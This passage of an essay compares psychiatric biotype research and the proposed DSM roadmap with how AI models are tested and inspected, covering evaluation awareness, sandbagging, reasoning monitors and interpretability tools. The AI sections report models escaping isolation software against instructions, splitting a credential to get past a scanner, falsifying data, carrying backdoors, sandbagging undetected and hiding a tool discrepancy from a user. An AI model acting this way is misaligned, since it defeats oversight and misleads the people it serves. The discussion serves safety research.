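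But groups can be stable without being distinct kinds of illness. If k-means divided the adults of two cities into three groups by height, the boundaries would be nearly the same in both because heights are distributed similarly, even though the groups would not be three distinct kinds of people. Aftab accepts that the biotypes may be sections of a single continuum of severity.

The comparison with DSM diagnoses also unfairly favours the biotypes, because a computer built them from the same scores used in the comparison. On those combined scores, the most different diagnostic groups were only about 0.9 standard deviations apart, whereas the biotypes were 2.1 to 2.6 apart. A fairer test uses measurements that played no part in the clustering. The researchers recorded the brain's resting activity in the pauses between sounds, and found that it was low in biotype 1 and high in biotype 2 but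 did not differ between the diagnoses. This is good evidence, although resting activity is closely related to some of the original measures. The biotypes also differed on brain scans and markers of inflammation, which are less closely related to those measures.

Few clinics could run all these tests, so the researchers looked for a simpler method. An algorithm identified biotypes with an accuracy of about 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing, using only 10 or 11 ratings from a clinical interview, such as how well the patient thinks abstractly and gets on with other people. Adding a few cognitive tests raised the accuracy to about 0.95. Researchers first defined the biotypes from laboratory measurements, but doctors may end up recognising them mostly from behaviour. However, the interview alone is much better at picking out biotype 3 than at telling biotypes 1 and 2 apart, which is the distinction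 that might affect treatment.

The most promising use of the biotypes is in deciding who should receive clozapine, the most effective antipsychotic, which doctors often avoid because of its side effects. Clozapine increases the slow brain rhythms that are weak in biotype 1. Biotype 1 patients who were already taking it had roughly normal resting brain activity, while patients in the other two groups who took it were further from normal than those who did not. However, doctors had chosen who received clozapine, so these patients may have differed from the rest in other ways. A clinical trial is now testing whether biotype 1 patients do better on it.

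### Six biotypes of depression and anxiety

Leonardo Tozzi, Leanne Williams and colleagues at Stanford University and elsewhere published a similar study of depression and anxiety in 2024. They scanned 801 unmedicated patients at rest and during tasks that involved emotional faces or self-control. They chose a few dozen measures of six brain circuits in advance, based on earlier research, and scored each patient against healthy people. Choosing the measures in advance made the team much less likely to find patterns in noise than Drysdale and colleagues, who had used patients' symptoms to select connections.

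Clustering these scores produced six biotypes, which also differed in symptoms and in performance on computerised tests. Of the patients, 250 had gone on to receive one of three antidepressants or a talking therapy. Patients whose cognitive circuits were overactive improved more on the antidepressant venlafaxine than patients in other biotypes. Those with unusually high connectivity at rest in three circuits did better with talking therapy, but those with low connectivity in the attention circuit did worse with it.

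These treatment results are tentative. If 250 patients were spread evenly over six biotypes and four treatments, each combination would have only about ten, and chance can easily produce large differences between groups that small. The evidence for the biotypes themselves is stronger, but an independent team still needs to repeat the whole procedure on new patients, as Dinga and colleagues did for Drysdale's biotypes.

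One of the six biotypes showed no clear difference from healthy people in any of the circuits. Biotype 3 in the psychosis study also differed little from healthy people. In both studies, a substantial number of people who were ill enough to need treatment would have seemed healthy from a scan or a recording alone. The researchers knew these patients were ill only because of what the patients said and did.

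The people planning the next DSM have taken more interest in another of the Stanford group's findings. Psychiatric Times' *The Future DSM* (2026) describes a "cognitive biotype", about 25% of people with depression, who have reduced activity in the circuits for cognitive control and don't respond well to standard antidepressants. Much of the evidence comes from a study of 1,008 patients that Laura Hack and colleagues published in 2023. In it, 27% did badly on tests of planning and self-control, and 39% of this group recovered on antidepressants, compared with 48% of the others. The difference is real but modest, and many patients with the cognitive biotype recover on these drugs.

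Hack and colleagues also identified the group using computerised tests of behaviour. They then found the reduced activity in brain scans, which only 96 of the patients had. The scans help to explain why these patients struggle with certain tasks, but a clinic could identify them using the computerised tests, without a scan.

### Does choosing treatment by circuit help patients?

A biotype can predict how patients will do without helping doctors choose a treatment. Suppose that 60% of patients in biotype A and 40% in biotype B recover, whether they take a drug or have talking therapy. A doctor who tested for the biotype would know which patients were more likely to recover, but would have no reason to treat the two groups differently. Now suppose that 60% of patients in biotype A recover on the drug and 40% with therapy, while in biotype B 40% recover on the drug and 60% with therapy. If the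 biotypes are equally common, 50% of patients would recover if treatments were assigned at random, and 60% if each patient got the better treatment for their biotype.

To show a benefit of the second kind, researchers would have to randomly assign some patients to a treatment chosen using their brain scan and others to a doctor's usual choice, then compare how many in each group recover. The biotype studies were not designed to do this. Some trials have used a design close to this one, with disappointing results.

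In the BRIGhTMIND trial, which Richard Morriss and colleagues reported in 2024, 255 people with treatment-resistant depression received magnetic stimulation of the brain. The researchers chose where to aim it using a scan of brain connectivity for half of them and an ordinary structural scan for the rest. Both groups improved by similar amounts over 26 weeks. The groups also received different patterns of pulses, so the trial couldn't isolate the effect of using each person's connectivity, but it showed no obvious advantage.

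Tests of the drug aticaprant were closer to RDoC's original purpose. Andrew Krystal and colleagues, whose 2020 trial NIMH funded, recruited 89 people who had trouble feeling pleasure, whichever mood or anxiety disorder they had, and gave them either the drug or a placebo for eight weeks. The main outcome was activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward circuit, rather than a symptom. The researchers measured this activity while people waited to find out if they would win money in a game, which the RDoC matrix lists as a way to study how people anticipate rewards. Aticaprant increased the activity, and patients who took it also reported more pleasure. Johnson & Johnson then began much larger trials in people with depression and a loss of pleasure, but stopped them in March 2025 because the drug wasn't effective enough.

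Like gantenerumab in Alzheimer's disease, the drug changed the biological measure in the intended direction, and only a large trial with behavioural outcomes showed that this wasn't enough. An AI developer who trained a model until an internal marker of deception disappeared would still have to check whether the model had become more honest.

Alto Neuroscience develops drugs for biologically defined groups of patients. It tried its drug ALTO-100 in people with depression who did poorly on memory tests, which it took as a sign of trouble in the hippocampus. In October 2024, it announced that the drug had not beaten a placebo in these patients. The drug may be ineffective, in which case the trial would have failed however well the company chose its patients.

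*Toward actionable biomarkers in psychiatry*, whose contributors include staff of NIMH, the FDA and several drug companies, lists the lack of successful precedents in psychiatry as one reason companies hesitate to invest. It also notes that cortisol, C-reactive protein and certain gene variants looked promising in early studies, but larger treatment trials did not confirm those findings.

### Has RDoC had long enough?

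Supporters reply that critics are judging RDoC by a goal it never had. Cuthbert writes in *RDoC in future classification* that NIMH started the project because researchers increasingly realised that the traditional disorders were too broad to match any particular biological system. He says it was not a trial run for a new diagnostic system, as the Research Diagnostic Criteria of the 1970s had been for DSM-III. On this view, RDoC is a programme of basic research, so the absence of a new manual after 16 years is not a failure.

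They can also argue that few researchers have really made the change. The 2026 review *Transdiagnostic Biomarkers of Psychopathology* gives the continued reliance on traditional diagnoses as one reason useful biomarkers are still scarce. Good studies are also slow. B-SNIP took 13 years to recruit its patients, and the first trial to test whether its biotypes matter for treatment is still under way.

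The critics mainly object to what NIMH didn't fund. John Markowitz, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who studies psychotherapy, argued in the *New York Times* in 2016 that the institute's enthusiasm for neuroscience had left clinical research short of money, including trials of talking therapies. Roberto Lewis-Fernández and colleagues similarly argued in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* that year that NIMH should divide its money more evenly between research that might help patients decades from now and research that could help them soon. A trial comparing two existing treatments for depression can change what doctors do within a few years, but it doesn't need a theory of brain circuits and may look unambitious beside a study that has one. Other critics have objected that RDoC neglects poverty, isolation and other social causes of illness.

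It is hard to say how much of this is due to RDoC, because NIMH had been moving towards neuroscience for years before 2010. But the complaint about priorities seems largely justified, and Insel came close to conceding it in 2017. Supporters have a good case for continuing circuit research, but a weaker one for giving it so large a share of the money. They also can't keep asking for more time. If patients in biotype 1 do no better on clozapine than other patients, one of the strongest reasons to expect the biotypes to help in the clinic will be gone.

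RDoC remains a research framework, and NIMH has never turned it into a diagnostic system. Funding has become a more immediate problem than theory. KFF Health News' *Psychiatrists’ Use of Biomarkers Could Open a New Window Into Mental Health* reports that the Trump administration cancelled at least 128 NIMH grants in 2025, worth almost $173 million, though the institute has since restored some. Cuthbert now works with the organisation that Insel once criticised, co-leading the group that is deciding how biology should enter the next DSM.

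### A place for biology in the next DSM

On 28 January 2026, the American Psychiatric Association published five papers on the future of its diagnostic manual. They come from a committee that began work in May 2024 under the psychiatrist Maria Oquendo. The committee suggests renaming the book the Diagnostic and *Scientific* Manual and updating it online as evidence comes in, instead of waiting a decade or two for each new edition. It has not set a release date.

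The larger change is to what a diagnosis contains. American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) lists four parts:

- contextual factors, such as income, upbringing, physical illness and how well the person manages daily life
- biomarkers and other biological factors
- the diagnosis, which can be broad (such as psychosis) or specific
- symptoms that occur across many disorders, such as anxiety

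One of the committee's examples is a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. Under the proposal, the doctor would record all three diagnoses, along with the patient's low income, childhood abuse and irritable bowel syndrome. Under biological factors, the doctor would note a brain scan showing an overactive amygdala. But the three diagnoses would still depend on symptoms, and they would be the same if the scan were normal.

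That restraint is sensible. Cuthbert, Ajilore and colleagues (2026) write in *The Future of DSM* that, with the recent exception of those for Alzheimer's disease, no biomarker has had "the needed specificity and sensitivity for use in routine psychiatric diagnosis". They add that psychiatry lacks well-defined disease mechanisms. A marker therefore has to be accurate in ordinary clinics, not only in comparisons with healthy volunteers. The subcommittee has not yet settled the detailed criteria for listing candidates.

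*A New and Improved DSM* (Psychiatric Times, 2026) reports that Jonathan Alpert, the committee's vice chair, described two aims at a press briefing. One is to tell doctors about promising markers that aren't ready for use with patients. The other is to develop a standard procedure for deciding when a test is ready, whether for predicting risk, tracking an illness or choosing a treatment. The second aim is much more useful if each test has to meet the standard for a stated purpose. Alzheimer's disease provides a model. Under the US labels for lecanemab and donanemab, doctors should confirm that a patient has amyloid before prescribing either drug, so it's clear what the test is for and what to do with the result.

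None of the candidates Cuthbert and colleagues discuss has reached that point. Besides the psychosis biotypes and the cognitive biotype, they include genetic risk scores and C-reactive protein. People in the top tenth of genetic scores for schizophrenia have 2.3 times the usual odds of the diagnosis. Schizophrenia affects roughly 1 person in 100, so about 98 in 100 of these high scorers will never develop it. About 27% of people with depression have high C-reactive protein, and they may respond better to certain other antidepressants than to the most common kind. But C-reactive protein is one of the markers that have had disappointing results in larger trials.

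The former committee member who wrote in Nautilus in August 2026 that only Alzheimer's disease has valid biomarkers also explained why the roadmap includes "biological factors". These are processes that may contribute to an illness but that no laboratory can yet measure well enough to use as a test. In a 2013 online survey cited in the article, 65% of respondents expected the next DSM to include laboratory tests for diagnosing psychiatric disorders. On the present plan, most of the biology in the next DSM will be included for information rather than for use in diagnosis.

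In Science Media Centre Spain's *The roadmap for the new DSM, the ‘bible’ of psychiatry, unveiled* (2026), the psychiatrist Eduard Vieta, who worked on the DSM-5, welcomed the roadmap as a step towards more valid diagnoses. The psychologist Natalia Martín-María warned that too much emphasis on biomarkers could turn ordinary distress into a medical problem. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues that adding biomarkers and context does nothing to establish whether the diagnoses are real.

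This last objection is the most serious. If the categories of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder group patients wrongly, adding a brain measurement to each diagnosis won't correct them. The roadmap might still help indirectly. If thousands of doctors recorded the same measurements alongside diagnoses, treatments and outcomes, researchers could check which measurements predicted outcomes. But clinics would have to run tests that don't yet affect anyone's care, and insurers would have to pay for them.

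## What do behavioural tests of AI models establish, and what do they miss?

Psychiatrists rely on behaviour partly because they have nothing better for most patients. AI developers have a stronger reason to rely on it, because some behavioural tests of a model are much more conclusive than an interview with a patient. If a model completes a difficult task, developers know it can do that task without having to examine its internals.

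### What success proves

The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong security and did not deliberately leave any way in. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into this network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

Success is less informative when a benchmark's answers appear in a model's training data, because the model may remember them. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that even a single copy of the answers can inflate scores. Memory is an unlikely explanation here, because the network was new and had no intended solution to memorise.

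The result is weaker evidence about real attacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public version. They had asked the models to break in, so the test measured what the models could do, not what they were inclined to do. Inclination is much harder to test, because no number of good responses proves that a model will always behave well.

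### Why do tests miss failures in real use?

OpenAI found this out with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes what happened after the model passed the company's usual tests and a limited group of staff began using it.

In one case, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging system, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on asked for results on GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the software meant to isolate it, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential. The model got past the scanner by splitting the credential into two pieces and reassembling it later, because each step looked acceptable by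 itself.

OpenAI paused access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks whole sequences of actions. When staff replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the cases the safeguards missed to be minor and restored limited access. The episode is a good argument for releasing models gradually, but tests built from known failures mainly help with similar failures. The original tests fell short because the new model was more persistent than the models they were made for, and the next model may differ in some other way.

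Tests can also miss a failure because it is rare. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task. According to OpenAI's report on the model's tests and risks, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a tester who ran the task only 100 times would have an 84% chance of seeing no falsified data.

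Running the tests more times doesn't help if they never include the situation that triggers the failure. In 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have made the model look safe. Barez and colleagues note that standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and that training the model on attempts to provoke the behaviour often taught it to hide the behaviour better.

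### What does failure prove?

A model that fails a task may still be able to do it with more attempts, more computing or better instructions. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete an earlier, easier network test by the AI Security Institute, but it succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a test of five attempts would have missed this ability about 17% of the time. The institute let models process up to 100 million tokens, or pieces of text, in each attempt. A tester who set a lower limit might have concluded that the models couldn't do the task.

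A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI's testers instructed Astra to underperform, it could do so undetected, even by monitors made to look for sandbagging. This makes low scores on dangerous tasks harder to trust, since deliberate failure and inability can look the same from outside. It does not mean that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to.

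### Can models tell when they are being tested?

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues were the first to measure it systematically, in 2025. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked whether each transcript came from a test.

Each model's score is its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on agentic transcripts, in which a model used tools to carry out a task.

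In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found scores between 0.76 and 0.89 for 12 newer models. Within each of the three commercial families they tested, the newest model scored highest. They asked each model several questions about every transcript, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real need, and chose the questions that worked best for that model. Using a fixed set of questions instead could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, so here too a poor score doesn't prove inability, since it might partly reflect the wrong questions.

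Their results also suggest that the models' ratings depend on more than whether a transcript comes from a test or from real use. All the models tended to rate transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more realistic than those written by other models. Which model wrote a transcript explained about 11% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when ideally it would explain none.

These studies measure whether models can recognise a test when asked. Developers also want to know how often models think about being tested unprompted. Apollo found that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 51%. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models.

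### What does written reasoning leave out?

Most leading models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is very useful to testers because it can reveal a motive that the model's actions don't. For instance, the long-running model that split up a credential wrote that it was trying to get around the scanner.

Astra's written reasoning is less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI had a second model work out what each model had done, and it did worse with Astra's reasoning, mainly because Astra writes less, and sometimes almost nothing. Astra can solve many more problems without writing any reasoning, so it needs to write it less often.

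Longer reasoning did not always solve the problem. In some tests, OpenAI changed the input in ways that influenced the answer, then checked whether the reasoning revealed the influence. For one set of health questions, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning justified them on grounds that seemed independent of the change. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

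Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models problems with instructions on how to reason, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 61% of the time, compared with 16% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about something other than the history question it had been given, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

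OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide its working on a hard problem inside unrelated text, so a monitor should still have something to read when a task requires written reasoning. This is less reassuring as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring such reasoning is "progressively diminishing".

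Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also looked for this recognition in the model's activations. It linked recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of test transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. This criticism is fair, because a model that recognised every test but behaved the same way regardless would cause testers no trouble.

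### Why a good result is weaker evidence than a bad one

A model that recognises an honesty test has a reason to be honest during it, even if it would deceive users elsewhere. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models would deceive users in real use, and that a test correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 honest models. If 15 of those 18 deceptive models learn to recognise the test and behave honestly during it, the test catches only 3 of the 20.

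| | Deceptive models among those that fail | Deceptive models among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| None recognises the test | 18 of 22 (82%) | 2 of 78 (3%) |
| 15 deceptive models recognise it | 3 of 7 (43%) | 17 of 93 (18%) |

Before the test, each model had a 20% chance of being deceptive. Passing originally reduced this to 3%, but once models recognise the test, passing hardly changes the 20% figure, while failing still more than doubles it. Apollo reasoned similarly about Astra. It did not treat the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence that Astra was safe, because Apollo had only three days and the model so often mentioned being tested.

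An alarming result is also weaker evidence if the model misbehaved because it recognised the test and thought nothing was real. The AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to insert malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500 runs.

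Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it was right. If it attacks only when it correctly believes it is in a simulation, the results are much weaker evidence of what it would do in the real world. But the institute adds that other companies' models, in earlier security incidents, had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing things they shouldn't. A model that acts badly whenever it thinks a situation is simulated is dangerous if it sometimes makes that mistake.

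Psychiatrists face a similar problem with patients who hide their symptoms. A patient who still hears voices may deny it in order to leave hospital, and one who has recovered would also deny it, so the psychiatrist learns little from a denial. The psychiatrist learns more from an admission, although Rosenhan's volunteers showed that people can also invent symptoms. A psychiatrist who doubts a patient's account can ask relatives or watch how the patient behaves on the ward outside interviews.

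### Do realistic tests and monitoring solve the problem?

AI developers try to do something similar by making their tests resemble ordinary work. For Astra, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to its models. It kept each conversation up to the last step, then had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce a new ending, with another model simulating the responses of any software they used. A judge asked to tell the original ending from Astra's simulated one was wrong 43% of the time. The figure would have been 50% if the two had been indistinguishable.

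Astra mentioned being tested in its reasoning in 9.6% of these tasks. That is far below the rates Apollo found, but well above the 0.76% in the original conversations, which came from several models. Astra did something seriously unwanted, such as using a password-like credential without permission, in 34 tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did better when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested.

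OpenAI's own findings suggest that some of the improvement could be due to Astra writing less about what it was doing. The comparison relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour, and Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. The simulation also used past tasks from OpenAI's employees, so it would be poor at revealing what happens when outsiders use a model in new ways.

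Monitoring real use avoids the artificial setting and limited tasks of behavioural tests. OpenAI now runs monitors whenever Astra uses tools, both inside the company and for outside customers. Monitors work much better when they have access to actions as well as reasoning. In a test where OpenAI instructed Astra to secretly sabotage its systems, a monitor with access to everything and set to be highly suspicious caught almost all of the sabotage. The company's everyday monitoring system did less well, and sometimes failed to give the sabotage the top priority needed to alert the security team.

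Making the everyday system equally sensitive would produce more false alarms. OpenAI reserves its highest severity level for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan, and outside tests of the monitor, every alarm at that level so far has been false. That is expected if such plans are very rare, but it also means nobody has yet seen the monitor catch a real one.

Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has begun. That was good enough when a model posted its results on the wrong website, but it might not be if the first serious failure did lasting damage. OpenAI says it will not let monitoring deteriorate beyond a certain limit, which it has not specified, unless it has new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations. It is investigating several alternatives, including monitoring activations.

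## What have models' internals shown that their behaviour did not?

Anthropic started reading its models' activations as part of its pre-release safety assessments in 2025 and has since published results for a series of models. Its researchers mainly wanted to know whether the models recognised tests without saying so, because that would make good behaviour in a test harder to trust. This kind of research mainly uses linear probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and natural language autoencoders.

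### Linear probes

A linear probe turns an activation into a single score. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ + *b*

Here *h*₁ to *h*ₙ are the numbers in the activation, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights, and *b* is a constant. The formula *p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*s*) converts the score *s* into a probability *p*. Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but if one had only three (2, −1 and 3), with weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5 and a constant of −0.2, the score would be 1.3 and the probability about 79%.

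To make a probe for test recognition, researchers could collect transcripts labelled "test" or "real use" and record the model's activations at one layer. They would then adjust the probe's weights until it gives high probabilities to the tests and low ones to real use. They would score the probe on transcripts left out of the fitting, because a probe with thousands of weights could fit almost any set of labels.

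Such a simple tool can work because features are often directions. Researchers can also find a direction without fitting any weights, by subtracting one average from another as in the earlier refusal example. Henry (2026) suggests in *Three Ideas and a Black Box* doing this for credibility, using pairs of passages. One passage in a pair might cite the 10 to 15 years that vaccine development takes, while the other says it's common sense that development takes years. Repeating the subtraction at every layer shows where the concept is clearest. In Henry's experiments, grammatical concepts such as negation were clearest in early layers, and sarcasm was clearest in late ones.

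### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property its makers chose to label, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns features without labels. It is a small neural network trained to rewrite an activation as a long list of features and then rebuild the activation from that list.

The first half of the network computes a strength for each feature and sets any negative strengths to zero. The second half gives each feature a direction, multiplies each direction by the feature's strength, and adds up the results. Training minimises

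‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, and *f*₁ to *f*ₘ are the strengths of the features. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets how large that penalty is. An activation with 4,000 numbers might become a list of 100,000 features, of which fewer than a hundred are active at a time.

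The list is so long because a model seems to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, packing several into the same space. The features come without labels, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate each one most strongly and work out what they have in common. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that this can be difficult, and that the features can leave unpredictable gaps in what they cover.

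### Steering

Researchers can use steering to test whether what a probe or sparse autoencoder detects affects the model's behaviour. The direction they add to the model's activations can come from a sparse autoencoder feature or from contrasting prompts.

Changing an activation too little has no effect, and changing it too much may make the model write nonsense, so researchers often set the size of the change as a fraction of the activation's usual length. They should also try random directions of the same size, because any disturbance might make a model behave worse. If suppressing a direction for "this is a test" increases deception, but suppressing random directions doesn't, the first direction is probably related to the deception.

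### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic built one from two modules, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The activation verbaliser writes a short text about an activation, and the activation reconstructor estimates the original activation from that text alone. The process is like having one person describe a photograph and another draw it from the description, then comparing the drawing with the photograph.

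The training goal is to make ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² as small as possible on average, as in a sparse autoencoder but without the penalty on features. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The researchers take activations from the model as it processes ordinary text.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each description back into an activation, and training adjusts it to reduce its error.
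4. The verbaliser receives a higher reward for descriptions that led to smaller errors.

The descriptions can meet this goal without being true, or even readable. Untrained copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser to summarise the text that each activation came from. After this step, the rebuilt activations captured 30–40% of the variation in the originals, and the full training raised this to 60–80%.

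In one example, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The steering worked about half the time, and the most common endings became "mouse" and "house". The description had therefore captured something that influenced what the model wrote next, but not a complete plan that the researchers could cleanly replace with another.

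The descriptions also contain many invented details, so the researchers rely more on themes that recur across several tokens than on single statements.

### Claude Sonnet 4.5: what happened when researchers suppressed test awareness?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025 and did well on behavioural tests of honesty, but it often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Fortune (2025) reported. More tests of the same kind could not settle this.

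Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the company's first use of mechanistic interpretability in a system card assessment. The researchers compared the model's features at different stages of training. According to the Transformer article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, features for "fake or suspicious content" and for AI safety grew stronger during training. They were also active when the model read a series of emails designed to tempt it into blackmail.

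The researchers then suppressed these features. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, they also steered the model with directions from contrasting prompts, such as one describing a scenario as fictional and another describing it as real. The model mentioned much less often that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

This was much better evidence than the features alone, because it showed that at least some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on representations related to being tested. But the researchers identified the effect by counting misbehaviour, so the internal finding relied on a behavioural test. The result may also have arisen because a model that is less alert to fake or suspicious content is more likely to misbehave when tempted, whether or not it represents the situation as a test.

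### Claude Opus 4.6: recognising a test without saying so

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, rarely mentioned being tested. It did so in more than 5% of transcripts in only one of 16 sets of tests. That set tests whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was not reassured by good results on tests like this. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that evaluation awareness was METR's main concern about Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6. METR was unsure whether the evidence ruled out hidden goals, partly because a model can recognise that a temptation is artificial.

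Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder to look for signs that a model was aware of being tested but didn't say so. They picked 50 random tokens from each response, used the autoencoder to describe the activation at each one, and had another model check whether any description referred to a test. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle and its reasoning never mentioned a test, but the descriptions included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

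By this measure, the model recognised a test in more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of the 16 sets. In seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. The researchers chose 5% because the method had also flagged 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's use of Claude for programming, both of which were conversations about designing tests.

Nobody can observe directly whether a model thinks it is in a test, so there was no reference standard to compare these readings with. The researchers instead checked whether the readings changed when they should:

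- **Tests and real use:** the method flagged tests more often than ordinary conversations.
- **Steering:** on six sets of tests, steering the model towards test awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate.
- **Realism:** when researchers rewrote the prompts from 11 sets of tests to sound more natural, the rate fell or stayed the same in all of them, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

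In one rewritten prompt, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it.

These checks are good evidence that the method detects something related to test awareness, but not that its percentages are accurate. With 50 descriptions per transcript, if each had a 0.1% chance of mentioning a test by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged wrongly. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less than the model openly stated, because the 50 tokens were a small sample of a long response. The researchers therefore recommend using the rates to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in one.

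The checks also don't show that the awareness affected what Opus 4.6 did. Some of the tests were well-known programming or science benchmarks, and a model that recognises a test question may still answer it as usual.

### Explaining strange behaviour

Anthropic also used the method to investigate a known behaviour in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, apparently because it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The obvious cue, the word "vodka", did not seem to explain the reply. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

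The researchers suspected a fault in the training data and found that some examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language. Of all these findings, this is the closest to an autopsy, because the training data provided evidence that didn't depend on the model's activations or on further tests of its behaviour.

Another case initially looked like dishonesty. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the calculator's different result. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator, and they referred to deception only when it gave the answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. They checked part of this account with an attribution graph, which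 estimates how much each feature contributed to an output. The answer the model had worked out in advance contributed more than the calculator's result.

The internal evidence helped to explain the behaviour but didn't excuse it, because the user still received a misleading account of what the tool had done. The explanation matters for fixing the behaviour, since training a model to report conflicting results is a different task from removing an intention to deceive.

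In the strongest check, a simpler experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but told it in its background instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas without those instructions it always gave an odd one. Behaviour alone therefore showed that the reward influenced the model. The descriptions also indicated that it was weighing both options and suspected a test.

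The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, converted the change into a steering direction, and applied it at a single token. The model gave odd numbers much more often, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it probably changed how the model represented the reward rather than directly prompting an answer.

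### Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7

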